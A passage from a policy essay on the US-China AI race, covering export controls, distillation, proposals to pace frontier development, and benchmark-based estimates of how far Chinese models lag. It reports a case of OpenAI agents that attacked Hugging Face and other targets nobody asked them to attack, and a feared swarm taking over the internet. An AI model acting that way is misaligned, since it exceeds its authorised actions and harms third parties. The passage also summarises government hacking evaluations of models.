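Lambert therefore objects to putting Chinese labs on the Entity List and to other proposals to restrict their models. Such measures would deprive American companies and researchers of tools they build on, while attackers abroad went on using them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing the companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the government still had not listed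 open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Lambert has a professional stake in the question, since he has built open models and writes largely for people who use them. He also wants American companies to keep making the best models.

Lambert makes a strong case that blacklisting would hurt Americans, but he says much less about whether withholding chips slows Chinese labs. American labs can use the same ideas as Chinese ones, as Amodei noted, and they have more compute to test them. Kimi's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked to them that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s.

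Lambert would answer that the investment needed to train a leading model has risen but access to building one has not fallen off, though he qualifies this with "yet". The argument also depends on labs continuing to publish, and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that they may stop.

### Wide use against the best model

Ding thinks that how widely a country spreads AI through its economy matters more than whether it has the best model. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which nearly every part of an economy can use. No country can easily keep such a technology to itself. Ding studied three industrial revolutions and found that the country that spread the new technology most widely became the leading economic power. Spreading it takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, and schools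 and colleges to train them.

Jeffrey Ding uses Japan as a cautionary case. In the late 20th century, many observers expected its lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics to carry it past the United States. Japanese productivity kept pace with America's in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says the logic of the chip controls "is rooted in monopolizing innovations", and that this goes against his historical evidence. He thinks Washington should focus on getting AI used across the American economy.

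Ding doesn't conclude that China is winning. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of China's rise give too much weight to new inventions. As of April 2025, he considered the United States better placed to spread AI, partly because many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing. Ding is an academic with no commercial stake in chip sales, though he has a thesis to defend.

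Others have since become more worried about America. Chan says Chinese policymakers are running "several different AI races", over efficiency, adoption and robotics, in which building the most capable model is not the main goal. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI and to spreading it worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that favours tighter controls, says American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China is and treats this as at least as serious as leaks in the controls.

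Ding may well be right about what makes countries powerful, but controls could still slow Chinese labs a great deal, even if they did little for American power. Chips also matter for the wide use of AI, as the rationing in the spring of 2026 showed. Ding's followers can reply that a lack of skills and cloud services holds back adoption more than a lack of chips does, and that domestic chips already handle much inference.

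More fundamentally, Ding and Amodei disagree about whether AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Ding expects AI to take decades to affect productivity across an economy, as those technologies did. If Amodei is right that a lead in AI could help a country extend that lead, being at the frontier matters far more than it did in Ding's three cases.

### The lag under tighter rules

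If efficiency and open knowledge can make up for missing chips, Chinese models should keep pace with or gain on American ones as the rules tighten. Lambert's estimate after Kimi K3 fits that prediction. Ding's argument implies nothing about the lag, and Huang's is consistent with a few bad years before Huawei's chips improve.

The record up to late 2026 is a poor test of whether restrictions can slow Chinese labs, because the labs could get around them. Chan thinks smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation probably all helped the labs stay close, along with their own efficiency. A steady lag under those conditions doesn't show how the labs would cope if they really could not get chips.

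The clampdown on remote access and distillation, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described in November 2026, should provide stronger evidence. If Chinese models stay as close to American ones through 2027 as they were in 2026, the case for efficiency will look much stronger. A wider gap would count against it, but Huang could still say that Huawei needed more time. Huawei's own forecast provides a way to test that claim. If the company has no chip to match the H200 by early 2028, it will be harder to argue that the controls sped up China's progress.

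## The view that Chinese progress depends on the American frontier

A third view is that Chinese labs move fast mainly because American labs went first. A follower can see which methods worked, train on the answers of stronger models and skip much of the trial and error. If that is how Chinese labs keep up, their pace depends largely on what American labs achieve and how much of it others can learn or copy. The United States could then slow them by guarding its models better or by slowing down its own labs.

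National security writers mostly want American AI to be better guarded. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), which followed the release of Kimi K3, states the complaint in its title. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' strategy.

People who want AI to advance more slowly for safety's sake also use this idea. They argue that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown would hold back both countries. Their opponents say that China would overtake American labs if those labs slowed down.

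### Homegrown and US-derived capability

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2026, divides the abilities of Chinese models by where they come from. Homegrown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their own work. A training environment is a set of automatically scored simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. American chips that Chinese labs buy or rent legally and methods that American researchers publish arguably count as US-derived sources too.

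The usual measure of the lag, in months, doesn't show whether Chinese labs advance independently or by copying the American frontier. Imagine two labs that are both six months behind the leader, one because it does everything itself and started late, the other because it copies each advance as it appears. As long as the leader keeps going at full speed, nobody could tell them apart by their scores. If the leader slowed down, the first lab would catch up and the second would slow down too. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want to replace the question about months with "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?"

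If American labs slowed down, distillation would yield less because the models available to copy would be weaker. Spies would find fewer new methods to steal, and Chinese engineers would have less capable American AI assistants. But a slowdown would not stop chip smuggling, which depends on Nvidia's output and on enforcement. So even if most Chinese capability were US-derived, slower American research would reduce only part of it, and governments would have to cut off the rest separately. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it seems relatively fixable.

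### What happens when the leader slows down

Suppose a Chinese follower is six months behind an American leader, both normally improve at the same speed, and the leader halves its speed for a year. Measured in months of progress at normal speed, the leader starts the year at 6 and the follower at 0. After twelve months at half speed, the leader reaches 12.

If the follower keeps its normal speed, it also reaches 12 and the gap closes. If it slows to half that speed because it loses its American sources, it reaches only 6, and the gap is still six months of progress.

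Most people would expect something in between. Let *d* be the share of the follower's progress that is proportional to the leader's speed. When the leader halves its speed, the follower loses half of that share, so it advances at 1 − *d*/2 of its normal speed and gains 12 − 6*d* over the year. The gap at the end is 12 − (12 − 6*d*), or 6*d*.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's speed | Follower's speed during the year | Gap at the end, in months of normal progress | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
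|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 0 | 0 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 3 | 6 months |
| All | Half | 6 | 12 months |

In this simple model, the leader keeps its whole lead only if all of the follower's progress depends on the leader, which is a demanding condition. But even if American sources accounted for only half of the follower's progress, a crackdown that cut them off completely could halve the follower's speed. Slowing American labs therefore looks much safer when the government closes the leaks at the same time.

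The last column shows how the usual measure of the lag, how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, could mislead people during a slowdown. In the middle row, the lag is still six months, as it was when the year began, although half the lead has gone.

How long a leader can slow down before a follower catches up also depends on the size of its lead. At half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month to a follower that keeps going at full speed, so a six-month lead lasts a year and a three-month lead lasts six months. Recent estimates of the lead cover roughly that range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, while a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, got six months from Epoch AI's index. Abu Baker argued that American labs could slow down for a month or so without risking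 the lead, and that this would only require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. The estimates support the first claim, since even a complete stop for a month would shorten the lead by at most a month.

A slowdown could turn out differently from the model for two reasons. First, a lab six months behind could keep learning from American models that are already out, and would run short of things to copy only as it got close to the leader. The follower would therefore keep most of its speed in the early months, which is bad for the leader. Second, and in the leader's favor, "half speed" may be half of a much higher speed than before. If AI had doubled the pace of American research but not of Chinese research, halving the American pace would only return it to its old level, and a follower moving at its own old pace would not gain on the American labs.

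### Slowing American labs first

Slowing down AI development is often called "pacing" in this debate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to do this through international coordination.

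Dario Amodei took up the cause in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

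Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

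China matters most at the second step, because American companies might slow down while Chinese ones did not. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rules out stopping altogether, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

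He therefore wants to slow American labs and restrict Chinese ones at the same time. In the worked case, export controls would limit the follower's own speed, while pacing would reduce what it could copy. The combination is more plausible than either measure alone, but it relies on the same leaky controls that Amodei's allies worry about.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious reason to favour a rule that stops everyone from speeding up. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it has no bearing on whether China would catch up.

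Lifland and his co-authors make the argument from dependence more directly. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had recently published *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations known as Plan A. In that scenario, the United States and China coordinate before either has serious regulation at home. By August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors thought it might be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. They argued that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote Plan A, came to the same conclusion in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wanted the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress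 "largely piggybacks" on American progress.

The group calls this kind of plan "Domestic-first Plan A". tilmanr and Schaeffer apply it to the case where no deal with China is possible and American companies slow down anyway. Slowing down at home first is less risky if China later joins, because the American lead only has to last until then. If China never joins, the outcome depends on how much Chinese labs would slow down on their own.

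Many American politicians don't accept that risk. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, answered that this kind of argument treats different rules as if they were the same. Americans benefit from clean-air laws whether or not China passes any, and they get some benefit from cutting greenhouse gases even if no other country does. By the same reasoning, a rule that stops American agents from breaking into other companies' computers is worth having whatever China does. A limit on the speed of AI development is harder to justify this way, because a rival that ignores the limit may gain an advantage.

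*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a different reason for thinking the United States can accept the risk. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country can use its compute to run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so the United States might be able to recover a lead it lost during a slowdown. This argument holds even if Chinese labs don't depend on American ones, but only if China remains short of chips. Parrack also discusses what would happen if the export controls failed during a slowdown.

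Others would rather save the lead for later. *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes a fallback for a world without a global pause. The leading companies, if they took the danger seriously, would stop together shortly before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and "burn the lead" on safety research until a less careful rival was about to catch up. They would wait until then because very advanced AIs could help with the research. A six-month lead would give them six months if the rival kept its full speed, or a year if the rival slowed by half without new American models to learn from. Any lead that American labs gave up by slowing down now would not be available then, so someone who prefers Alexander's fallback has good reason to ask how much Chinese labs depend on American models before supporting a unilateral slowdown.

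### Slowing both countries by agreement

The original Plan A avoids the problem of a rival that keeps developing AI, because the United States and China would both agree to ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, and all parties could verify what the others were doing. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later.

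Plan A also gives up the American lead on purpose. Labs would publish their research, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. Amodei wants to slow down and stay ahead, whereas Plan A would let China draw level in return for a slower and more transparent race. That may make the deal easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use current, safe applications. Because the parties would not trust each other, verification was central to the proposal.

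Chips make both verification and export controls possible, for much the same reasons. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI notes that big data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and the system might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The team thinks a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

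A harder problem is what happens if someone breaks the deal after a long pause. By then, researchers would have learned which techniques were too dangerous to use, and countries would have accumulated chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, the research group that published Parrack's analysis, warns that one secret project could use the banned techniques and have superintelligence within a week. That might tempt each party to cheat first. If the deal collapsed, Plan A would have countries destroy data centres built after it was made, to return them to roughly the compute they had before, but this would not erase knowledge of the banned techniques.

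Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. Even so, the two governments have started to talk. By mid-September 2026, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two sides to discuss pacing in their AI dialogue. During a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the move, but a hotline commits neither country to slowing down.

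Chinese commentators have been suspicious of the American debate. Days after Amodei's first essay, the state-run Global Times published experts' reactions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who wanted to race both aimed to contain China, and they called for more coordination among major economies and more open governance. They were not speaking for the government. Xi himself publicly committed in July to open-source AI and to spreading it worldwide. That commitment leaves room for talks on safety but doesn't fit easily with limits on what labs may build or publish.

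Their suspicion is understandable when Amodei proposes to coordinate with China while keeping American export controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, likewise insists that any American slowdown needs reciprocal Chinese restraint. If Chinese labs depend on American ones, Washington has some leverage without such threats, because an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, whether or not it signed. But China would also have less reason to sign if it could wait for a unilateral American slowdown and catch up without limiting itself.

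### Why followers may not stay behind

Labs that copy may also be able to invent, and may copy only because it takes fewer resources while someone else is ahead. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could move people and chips from imitation to original research, and their homegrown speed would rise. The worked case leaves this out by holding homegrown speed fixed. Anthropic itself says the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid "squandering" their advantage, which implies they could lose it.

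Chinese labs have already published original work, such as the architecture of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's form of attention that needs less computation. A reader of the newsletter AI Proem gave two more examples: Moonshot's MuonClip, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, and DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections, which change how information passes between a model's layers. The reader asked whether such advances were central to Chinese progress or exceptions to it. These advances don't show that Chinese labs would find the next major way to make models more capable as quickly as American labs would. Yao Shunyu's complaint that China has too few people willing to take risky research bets suggests that they might not.

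Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress derives from American work, although the case for a unilateral slowdown depends on it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such labs still stay fairly close to the frontier, perhaps because they are unusually efficient, because they borrow a great deal, or both. The security agencies say that Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, but the amount a lab took doesn't show how much worse its models would have been without it. The homegrown and American contributions also can't simply be added up, because some progress needs both. Distilled answers help a lab more if it has the chips to train on them, and a talented team gets more out of a stolen method. Removing either input could eliminate the same gain, so nobody can say what percentage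 of that gain was American.

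## How far behind Chinese models are

The size and direction of the lag matter because each of the three views implies something about it. Estimates from 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months. They differ because people tested different models on different tasks and counted the months differently, and few of them are simply wrong.

### Counting the months

The usual measure of the lag is backward-looking: how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. Anyone with dated scores can calculate it. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This is usually closer to what people want to know, but it has to be forecast.

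In December 2026, Raschka calculated how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. He used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The public had first been able to use a proprietary model at least that good on September 1, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

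This lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. If a lab releases a new flagship every four months and is 64 days behind each time, its lag climbs from 64 days to about 184 before dropping back, and averages about 124. Measuring only on release days therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

The size of the leader's latest advance doesn't affect the result. On December 3 the best proprietary model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind even if Anthropic had never released it.

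The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, which gives a lag of 52 days, and published the weights twelve days later, on November 4. The later date is better for assessing the risk from models that anyone can download. October 23 is better for assessing what Moonshot can build, although the day it finished training the model would be better still if outsiders knew it.

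### From test scores to a scale of ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. Averaging scores across several benchmarks is a crude way to rank models, because it ignores how hard each benchmark is and models have often taken different ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both problems by estimating students' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

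The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, treats models as the students. For its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task and p is the probability that the model solves it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

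The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI reports ability in points, like a chess rating, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of error of 28. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

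| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability therefore produces almost no gap in performance on easy tasks and a very large gap on hard ones. This is one reason two competent testers can disagree about how close two models are.

The formula also assumes that the ratio of 14 holds for every kind of task, an assumption that fits CAISI's own results poorly. GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and DeepSeek solved 46%, while both scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. The models may still differ on harder mathematics, but an evaluator who gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap.

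### DeepSeek V4 and the eight months

Comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well converts a gap in points into months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

These answers differ by six months mostly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its tests before it had results. The model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out. One was PortBench, a test CAISI built in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI does not publish its tasks. Another was a set of 285 hard hacking challenges. To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI ran the model on servers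 it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test.

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular Hacker News thread in which users called CAISI's evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its held-out benchmarks. The Decoder suspected a political agenda in its article *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI does belong to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench to check the results. But tests like this are kept secret so that developers can't train on them.

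Epoch AI offers a check from outside the government. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but it estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, as well as how hard the benchmark is. As of September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. This is close to CAISI's result, so the eight-month estimate looks right for DeepSeek.

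Lag estimates based on DeepSeek V4 Pro look too long for China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.0 on the ECI, between American models from October and November 2025, which puts it five to six and a half months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. By CAISI's tests, the best Chinese model was about eight months behind in April and about six months behind in June, when a different Chinese lab was in the lead.

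### Epoch's average of seven months

The longest consistent series comes from Epoch AI. For each day since 2023, it measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The average includes the days between releases, which figures measured only on release days leave out.

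Even a careful series of lag estimates jumps, because the frontier advances in steps. When Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus on March 31, 2026, GPT-5 was nearly eight months old. Qwen scores 149.4 points in Epoch's September table, just short of GPT-5. A week later Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scores 150.9 points and passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The next American model up was Gemini 3 Pro, which was less than five months old. A gain of 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, had cut the lag by three months.

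The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the average was six months. Both figures come from the same scores, and neither rule is obviously right.

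### Public tests and private ones

A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. Test questions end up in training data, and labs train models on tasks that resemble the test. Distillation may also help a model more on familiar tasks than on new ones.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and set score thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points. It measured the lag as the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January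 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

Some of that difference may come from the tests themselves. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the developers, and a host with a faulty set-up lowers the score. The method can also overstate the current gap. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 crossed a threshold that a closed model had crossed ten months earlier, the study recorded a ten-month gap, although it says the model itself was less far behind. Eight to ten months is therefore probably too high an estimate of how far the best open model trails.

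The pattern seems real, because CAISI also found it on models it hosted itself. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But it scored 42% on the secret PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

People sometimes cite a much smaller gap from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena. Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings, and leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win 56% of votes. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every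 rating, the same votes would produce a lead of only 1.6%. The votes also reflect which answers people like rather than whether a model can finish a long engineering task.

### One model, six lags

How far behind Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks when it announced the model on July 16, 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, on 30 of them, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay written in the days after the launch, points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot had not included, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

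The essay measured the lag on two scales, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the ECI. On each scale, it found the American models just above and below K3, and it also fitted trend lines to both countries' best models.

| Scale and method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Progress Index, counted by Raschka from the day the weights came out | 95 days |
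| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward-looking | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

Its author trusts the ECI more. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which uses hand-chosen weights, so the author regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

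The essay estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5 from a handful of early results, and Epoch later scored it at 157.3. Both scores fall between those of two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, so the estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months stands. But that range doesn't account for uncertainty in K3's score, and Epoch is 90% confident that the true score is between 154.7 and 159.7. If the American scores are exact, a score of 154.7 would put K3 about seven months behind, and a score of 159.7 would put it less than three months behind.

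The essay's forward-looking lag is the time from April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, until a Chinese model matches it. The essay put Mythos Preview at about 161 points. K3 appeared 3.3 months after the announcement and was about 5.5 points short. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that pace closing the gap would take nearly five more months, for a total lag of about eight months. The fitted trend for Moonshot gives 8.6 months, or late December 2026. Z.ai's trend, which was steeper but less certain, gives a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

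The forward-looking lag is longer because American labs had just made a large advance, which a backward-looking lag can't reflect. Though uncertain, the forward-looking figure is the better one for estimating how long defenders have to prepare for a freely downloadable Mythos.

### Hacking tests

Cybersecurity is the field where governments have tested Chinese models most closely. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41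 cases on average.

The two institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to break into. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months and called the results preliminary, since K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone.

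Shortly before, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported that the lag was shrinking. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a model from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

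This is compatible with K3's poor showing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. Chinese models were quickly catching up with the American models from the winter. The institute warned, however, that its result did not predict whether they would match the April jump as quickly.

In the latest estimate, from October 16, 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and the British institute used different tasks, so the two results don't show that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch also found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

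### Models that outsiders can't test

Every figure so far depends on the models that labs chose to release. For instance, the date when American labs reached the level of Mythos is debatable. Anthropic's staff had a version of it on February 24, 2026, the company announced it on April 7, and the public first got a similar model, Fable 5, on June 9. Measuring from the first of these dates instead of the last adds three and a half months to any lag.

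Chinese labs must have unreleased models too, but they probably hold them back for less time. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum exchange from the spring of 2026, began by noting that Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. The reply was that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, so the true lag was about six months. The couple of weeks is a guess, but Tang Jie also cited unreleased American models when saying in January that the gap might be widening, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported.

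If American labs began holding back their best models for longer, the lag between released American and Chinese models would shrink even if no Chinese lab had improved. Tests of released models can't distinguish this from real catching up.

Another bias comes from using open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. Epoch AI found an average US–China lag of seven months, but found that open-weight models trailed by only three months over almost the same years. Different matching rules may explain part of this difference, but the open-weight group also included Meta's Llama models, which are American and were for a time the best available to download. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with Chinese models only and found similar results from July 2024 onward, but notably longer lags before that.

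Since then, open-weight models have been a fairly good proxy for Chinese ones, but they may not be for much longer. If a closed model such as Qwen4-Max becomes China's best, open-weight figures will make China look further behind than it is. American companies could also retake the open-weight lead. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, and by Raschka's count it was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, so for now it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months.

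### Whether the lag has widened since 2023

Comparing estimates by different people would mix real changes in the lag with differences in method. The table therefore applies one rule to the whole period, using Epoch's scores from September 2026. It covers six models, each the best from China on the day it came out. For each model, the shorter lag is the time since the release of the American frontier model that scored just above it, and the longer lag is the time since the release of the one that scored just below it.

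| Chinese model | Released | Lag in months | Points behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | about 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 3.0 to 4.2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 3 |
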